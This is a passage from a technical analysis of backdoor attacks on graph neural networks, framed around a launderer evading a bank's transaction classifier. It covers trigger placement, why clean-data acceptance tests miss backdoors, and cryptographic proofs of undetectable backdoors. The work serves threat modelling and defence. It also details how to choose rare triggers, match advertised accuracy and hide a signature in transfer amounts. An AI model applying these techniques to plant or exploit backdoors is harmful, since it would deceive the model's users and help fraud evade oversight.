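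An attacker can easily place the trigger close enough to their own transaction, but to affect a stranger's, they have to link to something within a few steps of it.

The bank classifies whole graphs, so how far away a trigger can be depends on how the bank extracts each graph from its records. Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin graphs include only direct exchanges with the labelled transaction, so a trigger two transfers away isn't in the graph, however many layers the model has.

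Xi and colleagues also adapted GTA, their attack on pre-trained encoders, to node classification. They labelled 20% of the nodes, picked 100 subgraphs at random and replaced them with triggers, which had six nodes by default. They wanted the model to assign every unlabelled node within range of a trigger to the target class. The average numbers of neighbours below are calculated from the numbers of nodes and edges.

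| | Bitcoin | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5,664 transactions | 12,539 pages |
| Average neighbours per node | about 7 | about 17 |
| Accuracy of the untampered model | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Success of GTA | 89.7% | 69.1% |
| Success of the better version with one fixed trigger | 68.6% | 59.6% |
| Clean accuracy drop with GTA | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA did worse on Facebook because its features are all yes-or-no values, which makes changing them less effective. The denser network may also have mattered, because it puts more nodes within range of each trigger. When they enlarged the trigger from 3 to 15 nodes, success first rose and then fell slightly. They attribute the fall to the number of nodes in range eventually growing faster than the trigger's influence.

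The success rates apparently include nodes that were already in the target class, which makes up 27% of the Bitcoin nodes and 10% of the Facebook nodes. If the target class made up the same shares of the nodes near the triggers, and the model labelled all the nodes already in that class correctly, success on the remaining nodes would be about 86% for Bitcoin and 66% for Facebook.

These results also assume a powerful attacker. In this version of GTA, the attacker has access to the entire graph and the classifier, which the whole-graph version does not require. The attacker can also replace any subgraph, including links between other people's transactions. However, a launderer may need to change only one node's label, which is easier than changing every label in range. The Bitcoin result is therefore good evidence that a trigger can affect nearby transactions, but a poor estimate of how often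 a launderer who can only add transfers would succeed.

### Changes that are possible in the world

A graph usually represents something else, such as a program or a set of payments, and the attacker has to change that thing to change the graph. Xi and colleagues tested whether GTA still works under this condition, using 211 Android apps, some harmless and some malicious. The model takes each app's call graph as input, where a node is a method (a named piece of code) and an edge means that one method calls another. The average app has 5,737 methods. The researchers converted each app into a graph, added the trigger, and converted the result back into an app.

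To keep the app working, the attack left every original call in place and added only calls that do nothing. These had to start from methods the attacker controls. Of each method's 40 features, the attack changed only the 15 that count how often certain instructions occur. It only increased these counts, because an attacker can add instructions without removing any that the app needs.

| What the attacker could change | Success with these limits | Success without them |
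|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| Calls and features | 96.2% | 100% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. Xi and colleagues then checked the repackaged apps by hand, and all of them passed. They installed and tested the apps on an Android device, confirmed that the added calls were still present, and ran the affected methods while looking for crashes and errors.

The rates match whole numbers of apps out of 106, half the dataset. If 106 is the total, the limits prevented the attack on only four apps when both calls and features could change. That total would include apps already in the target class, but even if all four failures were among the roughly 55 other apps, the success rate on those would be about 93%.

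This is good evidence that practical limits don't necessarily stop an attack. The limits may matter more in a small transaction graph than in an app with thousands of methods, which offers many more places to add harmless calls. Xi and colleagues admit that someone who decompiled an app might find and remove the calls that do nothing.

Some attacks produce only an altered graph. *PhantomCall* (2026), a paper on adversarial examples for malware detectors, compares its method with one such attack, SRL. SRL alters a program's control-flow graph but does not produce a program that runs, so the comparison omits it for a detector that reads raw bytes.

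Xi and colleagues list several settings where their attack may be impractical. People generally cannot change their fingerprints to match an altered graph. It is hard to verify that a chemical compound exists for a given molecular graph. In a social network, an attacker may control only a few accounts, and the network's normal changes may undo the effect of fake links.

Their main experiments on pre-trained encoders altered molecular graphs without showing that anyone could make the resulting compounds. They are evidence of how a tampered encoder treats triggered graphs, but they do not show that someone could carry out the attack with real chemicals.

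Attackers also have to leave some parts of a graph in place because the crime depends on them. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017) gives the example of a phishing email with a malicious attachment. The attachment has to read data to infect a computer, so the attacker cannot remove that step from the graph of system calls.

The same reasoning gives the following limits for the launderer in the bank example.

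| Change | Can the launderer make it? |
|---|---|
| Add transfers between their own accounts | Yes, at some cost in fees and time, and at the risk of attracting attention |
| Send money to a stranger's account | Usually, if the payment system does not ask the recipient first |
| Choose the amount and date of a new transfer | Yes, within the money available, but they cannot backdate it |
| Edit or delete a past transfer | Only with an insider's help or a break-in |
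| Leave out the transfers that move the illicit money | No, because the scheme depends on them |

Zhang and colleagues' trigger can require removing connections. A launderer cannot remove a past transfer from the bank's records, but one who plans ahead can arrange new transfers so that the unwanted connections never exist.

### What recent papers count as realistic

An attacker may be unable to insert a trigger even if limits make it look normal. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, criticise earlier attacks, including GTA, for lacking reasonable limits on triggers. This criticism is fair for most of the GTA experiments, but they overlook the Android test. Their own attack keeps the altered graph or node similar to the original and each feature within its usual range and of the right type.

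These limits make the trigger harder to notice, but the launderer might still have no way to insert it, even if an altered amount would look normal in the bank's records. For whole graphs, Dong and colleagues choose the trigger nodes at random, and in the bank's data some of those nodes could be other people's transactions. For single nodes, their method also removes edges to reduce the neighbours' influence.

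Other papers limit the attacker to actions an ordinary user could take. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022), the attacker adds nodes and edges, for instance by uploading a few papers to a citation network. The paper notes that this works only if the trigger is small. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* likewise limits the attacker, once the model is in use, to attaching triggers to the target nodes. Chen and colleagues' attack needs just one new link when the attacker targets their own node, whereas earlier attacks may require several new accounts with particular features.

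Chen and colleagues also found that triggers tailored to their surroundings, such as GTA's, can become less effective when node features change later. They added random noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbours, to imitate users who update their profiles after the attacker has designed the trigger. On ACM, a network of academic papers, most attacks with tailored triggers became much less successful as the noise increased, while those with fixed triggers usually became only slightly less successful.

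The noise was artificial and the links stayed the same, so the result is only a rough guide to a network in use. But it suggests that a launderer's tailored trigger could fail if other customers' transfers change the graph before the bank classifies it. An experiment that inserts a trigger and tests it immediately would not reveal this problem.

### What feedback the attacker needs from a hosted model

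The attacker may not see the labels that a hosted model returns to the bank. Zhang and colleagues' attack doesn't need them, because the attacker chooses both the trigger and the target class before training. GTA needs the part of the graph that the trigger will replace, but no labels from the model in use. Luo and colleagues' attack needs the labels returned for a few trial triggers if the attacker wants to cause a particular label.

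Feedback can also help an attacker who doesn't strictly need it. A launderer working with a dishonest supplier could test planned transfers on the supplier's copy of the model before making them. These tests would be a good substitute for the bank's labels if the copy still matched the hosted model and the launderer could predict what else would be in the graph. If the bank has retrained the model or the platform has replaced it, results from the old copy could be misleading.

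If the platform offers the same model to the public, the launderer could also become a customer and submit trial graphs. The bank could not prevent this by keeping its own labels private. Without such access, the launderer has only indirect signs of whether the trigger worked. A human investigator or a separate rule might have blocked a transfer. An account that stays open is weak evidence that the trigger worked, because the bank may still be investigating.

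The "attacker's knowledge" field should therefore state whether the attacker can see labels, how soon the labels arrive, and how many trials the attacker could make before someone noticed. If a threat model for the bank assumes unlimited queries, it should name the service or account the launderer would use to make them.

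## What a test on clean graphs can and cannot show

A backdoored model can pass the bank's acceptance test even if the supplier doesn't cheat during the test, because ordinary records rarely contain the trigger.

### How often a test graph contains the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in a share $p$ of ordinary graphs. The probability that a random sample of $n$ test graphs contains it at least once is

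$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the bank tests 1,000 graphs, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is about 9.5%. A graph with the trigger can expose the backdoor only if it is illicit, because the backdoor makes the model answer "licit", which is correct for a licit graph. The last column of the table assumes that half of the test graphs are illicit.

| Test graphs | Chance that at least one contains the trigger | Chance that at least one illicit graph contains it |
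|---|---|---|
| 220 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |

Finding such a graph would hardly help the bank, because a model that is 73% accurate makes about 270 mistakes on 1,000 graphs, and one more would not stand out. The bank would need at least 200 million labelled graphs before the extra mistakes exceeded the normal variation in the total.

Attackers have good reason to choose a rare trigger, because a model learns to recognise an unusual pattern more easily. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) counted how often small patterns of three or four nodes occur in four datasets, then tried the patterns as triggers on three kinds of GNN. They report that rarer patterns made more effective triggers. An attacker with some of the training data can estimate $p$ the same way before choosing a trigger.

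The bank also has no untampered copy of the model for comparison. In the earlier example, it sees the backdoored model's score of 161 out of 220, above the pass mark of 154, but not the untampered model's 165. Even if the bank knew that an untampered model is 75% accurate, it would expect the score to vary by about six graphs either way, depending on which graphs it drew.

### What a passed test establishes

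A score of 161 out of 220 is good evidence that the model's accuracy on similar graphs is between about 67% and 79%. This holds if the test graphs are a random sample of those the bank will classify and the attacker had no influence over them. The test can also rule out a corrupted file, a model trained for a different task, and poisoning heavy enough to ruin the model's general performance.

A test on clean graphs cannot bound the attack success rate, because that rate depends on triggered graphs, which the test almost never includes. A backdoored model that assigns 80% of triggered graphs to the target class could get the same score as one that assigns all of them. This follows from sampling alone and doesn't require the cryptographic methods used to prove that some backdoors cannot be detected.

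Average accuracy measured after the model goes into use has the same weakness. If launderers put the trigger into 100 of the next 100,000 graphs and the model labels 80 of these as licit, the bank's overall accuracy falls by at most 0.08 percentage points.

### How large a drop can go unnoticed

Sheng and colleagues report one of the larger accuracy losses for a successful graph backdoor. On DD, a dataset of 1,178 protein graphs, accuracy was 74.2% for an untampered GIN and 68.2% for the backdoored one. They kept a tenth of the graphs, about 118, for testing.

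The standard error measures how much a score typically varies with the choice of test graphs. For the untampered model it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.742 \times 0.258}{118}} \approx 0.040,$$

or four percentage points. The six-point drop is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. A common rule is to raise an alarm only if an honest model would score that low less than 5% of the time, which here means a score below 67.6%. The backdoored model's 68.2% is just above that.

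If 68.2% is the backdoored model's true accuracy, a new sample of 118 graphs would raise the alarm about 44% of the time. To find the number of graphs needed for an 80% chance, let $a$ be the honest accuracy and $b$ the backdoored accuracy:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{a(1-a)}+0.842\sqrt{b(1-b)}}{a-b}\right)^2.$$

With $a = 0.742$ and $b = 0.682$, this gives roughly 340 graphs. The required number grows with the inverse square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many graphs.

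None of the accuracy drops in Sheng and colleagues' main GIN experiments would have alerted a tester. The last column shows a variant in which they randomly removed some of the trigger's edges. The test graph counts and standard errors follow from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Test graphs | Untampered | Backdoored | Drop in standard errors | Backdoored, altered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
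| DD | about 118 | 74.2% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 75.4% |
| Mutagenicity | about 434 | 80.8% | 78.7% | 1.1 | 78.5% |
| Proteins-full | about 111 | 74.0% | 69.9% | 1.0 | 68.1% |

On DD, the variant with altered triggers was more accurate than the untampered model, and its attack success rate was 98.6%. The variant barely differs from the basic attack on DD, because a four-node trigger there usually has no edges to remove, yet it was seven points more accurate. Sheng and colleagues attribute the similar success rates to the small number of edges.

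Much of the six-point drop could therefore be chance. But accuracy was 67.7% with the basic trigger on random nodes and 66.8% with it on the least important ones, which suggests that part of the drop is real. Sheng and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each model or how much the results varied, so a threat model should not give six points as the accuracy lost to a backdoor.

An untampered copy would make the comparison much more sensitive, because the bank could run both models on the same graphs. A six-point drop on 118 graphs is a net loss of seven correct answers. If the supplied model got seven graphs wrong that the untampered copy got right, and never the reverse, the probability of this by chance would be below 1%. If it got 20 wrong that the copy got right, and 13 right that the copy got wrong, the probability would be about 15%. The bank could train its own model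 for comparison, but two untampered models trained separately also disagree on some graphs.

### Mistakes on illicit graphs

The same test is more informative if the bank also counts how many illicit graphs the model labels as licit, because a backdoor planted with changed labels can make the model predict the target class more often even when the trigger is absent.

Zhang and colleagues' figures show this effect. The table compares the drop in overall accuracy with the increase in clean graphs from other classes that the model assigned to the target class. The standard errors are calculated from the numbers of test graphs.

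| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test graphs | 220 | 494 | 1,660 |
| Drop in overall accuracy | 3 points | 2–3 points | 3 points |
| The same in standard errors | 1.0 | 1.0–1.5 | 2.9 |
| Test graphs outside the target class | 110 | 245 | 866 |
| Increase in those labelled as the target class | 5 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| The same in standard errors | 1.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 |

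On the Twitter dataset, the drop in overall accuracy would not look suspicious, but the increase in fake accounts labelled "genuine" would if the user knew that a model without a backdoor makes this mistake 19% of the time. On Bitcoin, the dataset closest to the bank's task, neither measure would look suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to a general loss of accuracy, but this can't fully explain the result on Twitter. If the model had made more mistakes on fake accounts and done no better on genuine ones, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 4.5 points. It fell by only two or three, so the model must have become better at recognising genuine accounts, as one would expect if it had started to favour that label. A likely reason is that the attack relabelled about 25 fake accounts in the training set as genuine.

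The check is worth doing anyway because missing an illicit graph is the mistake that matters most to the bank. But an honest supplier could deliver a model with the same bias if its training data contained mostly licit graphs, and a dishonest supplier who expected the check could correct the bias before delivery.

### Why a drop does not identify a backdoor

Even a drop too large to be chance has many innocent explanations. The supplier's training graphs may come from different years or countries than the bank's, the bank's labels may contain errors, or the supplier may have chosen a weaker design.

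The choice of design can affect accuracy more than a backdoor does. On Twitter, Zhang and colleagues' three untampered GNNs ranged from 69% to 72%, a gap as large as the drop their attack caused. In Khan and colleagues' experiments on graphs made from small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), untampered models ranged from 52.6% for a GCN to 68.0% for GraphSAGE. A backdoored GraphSAGE scored 66.8%, so a bank choosing between it and the untampered GCN on accuracy alone would have chosen the backdoored model.

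Backdoors may also be uncommon among supplied models. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test flags 80% of the models with backdoors and 5% of those without. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 80 with backdoors and 495 without, so only about one flagged model in seven would have a backdoor. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how common backdoors are.

A low score is still a good reason to reject a model, whatever caused it. But the bank cannot tell from the score whether anyone tampered with the model or, if so, what the trigger is and which class it leads to.

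### How a supplier can match the advertised accuracy

The supplier of a backdoored model can measure its accuracy and advertise that figure truthfully, so a test score that matches the claim does not rule out a backdoor.

Xi and colleagues describe another way to make the figures match, which they call "model restoration". This is the GTA step mentioned earlier, in which the attacker retrains the classifier released with the tampered encoder.

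For example, suppose the encoder gives each graph one number, and the classifier labels a graph licit if its number is above 3. If the tampering lowers every clean graph's number by 0.5, a licit graph that scored 3.3 now scores 2.8, and the classifier wrongly labels it illicit. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 restores every clean graph's old label but does not change the tampered encoder.

The attacker can also limit the accuracy loss earlier, while tampering with the encoder. GTA alternates between training steps that preserve the encoder's behaviour on clean graphs and steps that improve the attack. When Xi and colleagues increased the ratio of preserving steps to attack steps from 0.125 to 8, both the accuracy loss and the attack success rate fell. A supplier who knows the bank's pass mark can choose a ratio that lets the model reach it.

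The attacker could also train several backdoored models and deliver the most accurate one. If accuracy varies by several points between training runs, as Sheng and colleagues' results on DD suggest it might, this could hide the drop in accuracy caused by the backdoor.

If the bank receives only an encoder, it has no finished model to check against the claim. It can train its own classifier and then test the whole system, but a poor result could come from the bank's own training.

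### Trying every possible trigger

The bank could put possible triggers into its test graphs rather than wait for the trigger to turn up in ordinary records. It would insert each candidate pattern into, say, 100 illicit graphs and check whether the model starts to label them licit.

Whether this is practical depends on the number of candidates. A pattern with $m$ nodes has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, each of which may or may not have an edge. If each node also has one of $L$ labels, the number of patterns is at most

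$$2^{m(m-1)/2} \times L^m.$$

Each node in Mutagenicity, one of the datasets Sheng and colleagues used, has one of 14 labels. These labels are features of the nodes, not the classes that the model predicts. Four nodes allow $2^6 = 64$ arrangements of edges and $14^4 = 38{,}416$ ways to assign labels, or about 2.5 million patterns. The times below assume that the bank can make 10,000 predictions per second, enough to test 100 patterns on 100 graphs each.

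| Trigger | Patterns, at most | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes, 14 labels (Mutagenicity) | 2.5 million | 7 hours |
| 4 nodes, 89 labels (DD) | 4 billion | 1.3 years |
| 8 nodes, 14 labels | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 126 million years |

These are upper limits because the formula counts a pattern again whenever its nodes appear in a different order. Removing the repeats reduces the eight-node search to a little over 3,000 years at best.

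Most of the growth comes from the labels. Without them, there are only 11 different patterns with four nodes and 12,346 with eight, and the bank could test all of them in about two minutes. But the trigger that Zhang and colleagues used on Twitter has 13 nodes, and there are about 50 trillion patterns of that size even without labels.

The bank's transactions also have amounts and dates, which can take far more than 14 values. If the bank sorted each into ten ranges, a node could have 100 combinations, and four nodes would give 6.4 billion patterns, which would take about two years to test. The search could still miss a trigger that depends on differences in amount within a range.

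An exhaustive search is therefore feasible only for small triggers with few possible features, and only if the bank can make as many predictions as it likes. If the model is hosted and the platform allows 10,000 queries a day, even the seven-hour search would take 67 years. A bank that has the model's weights can use them to guide the search instead of trying every pattern.

The bank may be able to activate a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. One version of Zhang and colleagues' Twitter attack gives every graph a new random subgraph. Someone who tried random subgraphs of many sizes and densities against that version would have had a good chance of activating the backdoor after relatively few attempts.

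One pattern that changes the prediction for nearly every graph would suggest a backdoor. A pattern that changes only some predictions is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues' trigger also misled an untampered model on some Bitcoin graphs.

GTA avoids a shared pattern by tailoring the trigger to each graph, so a trigger that works on one graph may do nothing to another. Xi and colleagues chose this design partly because a fixed trigger makes the triggered graphs easy to detect.

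The bank could search each graph separately, but it would often find adversarial examples that cause errors even in a model without a backdoor. Without one pattern that works on many graphs, the bank has no clear way to tell these examples from a backdoor by trial and error.

### When a backdoor costs accuracy

A backdoor can reduce accuracy because the same weights have to detect the trigger and classify clean graphs. Recent experiments show that the drop in accuracy is sometimes large, but that attackers can usually avoid it.

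Changing the labels of many training graphs has the clearest effect. Khan and colleagues (January 2026) planted three triggers at once in a GCN, varied the share of training graphs they altered for each trigger, and tested on 10,000 of the photograph graphs. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (March 2026) gives accuracies for single nodes in Cora, averaged over five runs, after an attack with BA-Logic or EBA-C. EBA-C is an older attack, adapted for the paper to work without changing labels.

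The last column shows roughly how many labelled graphs or nodes a user would need for an 80% chance of noticing the loss, based on the earlier formula. This estimate assumes the user knows exactly how accurate an honest model would be.

| Attack | Accuracy loss | Attack success rate | Labelled inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 1% altered per trigger | 0.5 points | 99.7% or more | 57,000 |
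| Khan and colleagues, 10% | 1.4 points | 99.9% or more | 8,000 |
| Khan and colleagues, 20% | 4.5 points | 99.9% or more | 750 |
| Khan and colleagues, 30% | 11.3 points | 100% | 120 |
| BA-Logic on Cora | 0.2 points | 98.5% | 230,000 |
| EBA-C on Cora | 9.6 points | 29.1% | 100 |

At 30% per trigger, Khan and colleagues put triggers into about 36,000 graphs, for a training set of 45,000. The bank could probably notice the resulting loss with its 220 test graphs. But altering 1% per trigger already gave a success rate above 99%, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by altering more. Cora has only 2,708 nodes, too few for anyone to notice BA-Logic's loss.

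The results for EBA-C show that an attack can be easy to notice and still not work well. Khan and colleagues found the same when they replaced parts of each graph with three different triggers instead of adding the triggers as extra nodes. On MNIST, a dataset of graphs made from handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 18.1%, and two of the three triggers succeeded less than 22% of the time. A model that inaccurate would fail any acceptance test. On the photograph graphs, though, replacement lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

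In other cases the backdoored model is more accurate than the untampered one. The paper on BA-Logic compares seven attacks on a graph attention network using Flickr, a network of images. Six of the seven backdoored models scored higher than the untampered model, by up to 1.6 points.

Heavy poisoning may be less visible when the labels stay the same. Lin and colleagues (August 2026) varied the share of poisoned nodes from 10% to 100% and report that accuracy changed only within a limited range. Their attack doesn't change the labels, so the model never learns from false ones, which probably explains much of the difference from Khan and colleagues' results.

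The evidence that large triggers reduce accuracy is weaker. Zheng and colleagues write that they limited their triggers to four nodes partly because larger changes reduce the clean accuracy of more models. Xi and colleagues found that the accuracy loss grew slightly as the trigger grew from two to six nodes, but it stayed below 3.6 points.

Newer experiments show that trigger size has little or no effect. Khan and colleagues varied the trigger from 2% to 30% of the average graph size, and the loss stayed between 0.4 and 1.0 points with no clear trend. Lin and colleagues used triggers of 1 to 15 nodes and found that accuracy varied by no more than 5%. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (October 2025) reports negligible changes for triggers of three to seven nodes, but does not give the accuracies.

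The bank should not assume that a backdoor in a small model would be visible in its acceptance test. A backdoor might be easier to detect in a small model because the model has less spare capacity. Xi and colleagues explain the effect of larger triggers in a similar way, saying that they take up more of the network's capacity. They also attacked GCNs with one, two and three layers, and the attack's success rate rose from 95.4% to 99.1% as layers were added. But the accuracies they list appear to be those of the untampered models, so the experiment does not show whether the smaller models lost more accuracy.

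## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The tests in the previous section miss backdoors because ordinary graphs rarely contain the trigger and there are too many possible triggers to try. A cleverer test might do better, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every practical test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

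In their example, a bank pays a training service to build a model that approves or rejects loans, then checks the model's accuracy on held-back data. The service is malicious and keeps a way to get any application approved by slightly changing it, such as in the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell these changes to customers.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the situation with three procedures. Train is what an honest service would run, and it produces a model $f$. Backdoor is what the malicious service runs instead, and it produces a model $f_b$ and a secret key $k$. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the other label:

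$$x' = \text{Activate}(x, k), \qquad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \gamma, \qquad f_b(x') \ne f_b(x).$$

Let $A$ be a test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(f_b)=1] - \Pr[A(f)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(s).$$

Here $s$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(s)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/s^c$ for any constant $c$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a power of $s$. An efficient test that flags 5% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

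The terms "black-box" and "white-box" here describe the user's access to the model, not the attacker's. Black-box undetectability applies to users who can submit inputs and see only the outputs. White-box undetectability applies to users who can also see every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies, the training data. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a user who has the weights can also run every test that needs only outputs.

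Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for users who learn only averages, such as the model's error rate. The bank's acceptance test measures only such averages.

### A backdoor that needs a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their first construction by describing a kind of combination lock. The model treats the input as a string of bits and splits it into groups. A secret list specifies whether each group must contain an odd or even number of ones, and the lock opens only if every group matches. With 128 groups, an ordinary input opens the lock with probability $2^{-128}$, while someone who knows the list can open it by flipping at most one bit per group. But anyone who reads the model's weights can find the list.

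A digital signature fixes this. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The supplier puts only the public key in the model. The model reads each input as a message $w$, a label $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$f_b(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ f(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

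The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who finds such an input without the secret key has forged a signature. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

A user who has the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may notice that the model contains a signature checker. The proof therefore shows only that the backdoor is undetectable to users with black-box access.

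In the bank's case, the launderer would have to write the signature into the transaction graph. Suppose the signature has 256 bits and the launderer hides it in the cents of new transfers. The two digits of cents in each transfer hold about 6.6 bits, so the signature would take 39 transfers. That many would stand out in graphs as small as Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin graphs. The launderer would also need to control the message $w$, because the signature would become invalid if someone else changed $w$.

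### Why fine-tuning may not remove it

The signature checker outputs "no" for every input the user can produce, so in most natural versions of the construction, training on those inputs does not change the checker's weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a supplier can make an entire network immune to gradient descent, the usual training method. The supplier runs three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, so gradient descent changes nothing. The new network gives the same answers as the original but is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

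This proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, unlike the units in most GNNs. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network would also notice that training had no effect. The signature backdoor is harder to notice, because training can still change the rest of the model.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for two much narrower classes of model. Models in both classes have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves fixed.

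In the first, called random Fourier features, the model computes

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to an odd multiple of one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. For example, terms of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 become −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, so their sum goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the label changes.

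Distinguishing these vectors from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these same problems being hard.

The other class uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The attacker hides a pattern that affects only a few of the inputs. Detecting it would require solving a version of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding such a pattern in noisy data. Researchers believe this problem is also hard.

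In both cases, the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A practical weakness of the Fourier backdoor is that anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other and obtain the key.

These proofs apply only to suppliers who control the training, not to the data poisoning attacks described earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning attacks not to meet the white-box definition of undetectability, because existing defences can find statistical traces of poisoned data.

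### Models that are statistically close

Under the proofs so far, someone with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) largely rules this out for a class of deep networks. It shows that the honest and backdoored models are almost equally likely to have any given set of weights, so even unlimited computing power gives a tester little advantage in telling them apart.

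Their proof places three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ inputs by a random matrix $A$ that reduces them to $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Its entries come from a normal distribution and stay fixed during training.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor.
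- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

To plant the backdoor, the supplier picks a random vector $z$ in which each entry is $+1$ or $-1$, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. The inputs $x$ and $x + z$ then give nearly the same result. For example, if a row of $A$ is (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) and $z$ is (1, 1, 1), the inputs (3, 5, 2) and (4, 6, 3) both give −2.9.

The backdoor is hard to detect because an honest matrix also has many such vectors when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Finding one from the matrix alone is believed to be infeasible, but the supplier knows one from the start.

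The statistical distance between the two kinds of model is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the distance is $\varepsilon$ and honest and backdoored models are equally common, no test can identify a model correctly more than $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ of the time. The table assumes the distance is exactly $\sqrt{m/n}$, although the true value also depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

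| Inputs $n$ | First-layer outputs $m$ | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Best possible test is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 50.5% of the time |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 79% |

The last row gives the size of the first layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, a model that turns small pictures of clothing into vectors. At that size, the bound gives the supplier little protection. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance as an open question.

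They also show that a simple test achieves an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, so nobody can improve the bound much. The test adds up the squares of the entries in $A$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. But the total typically varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to another, so the test would be right only about 51% of the time.

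### What the key holder gains

The backdoors discussed so far let a small change to the input produce a different answer, while Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor gives nearly the same output for inputs that should be far apart. A launderer could start from a licit graph and use the key to make a different input that the model treats as almost identical to it. But the supplier draws $z$ at random, so there is no reason to expect the new input to describe a useful laundering scheme.

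A backdoor's strength is measured by comparing how close together the outputs can get with and without the key. If the strength is above one, the key holder can get the outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can. In the theorem, the strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

In experiments with a single layer of 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the planted vector gave an output of length $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$. The shortest output that three ordinary search methods found had length 0.13. This suggests a very strong backdoor, but the supplier planted the vector so precisely that the proof of statistical closeness no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think such models may still be impossible to tell apart from models without a backdoor in practice, but they haven't proved it.

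They also criticise Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier construction and put its strength below one. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor is still valid, but the supplier gains no real advantage from planting it. The criticism does not apply to the signature construction.

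### Do the proofs cover GNNs?

Two other papers extend the white-box results. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers more kinds of network by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Such obfuscation is still far too slow to use, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in this setting must contain scrambled circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the sparse-pattern idea to image classifiers that are already trained.

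| Result | User sees | Models covered | What hides the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Fourier features | All weights and training data | One hidden layer with random weights | Hard lattice problems |
| Random ReLU networks | All weights and training data | One hidden layer with random weights | Hard sparse-pattern problem |
| Obfuscation | All weights and structure | Networks built from scrambled circuits | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
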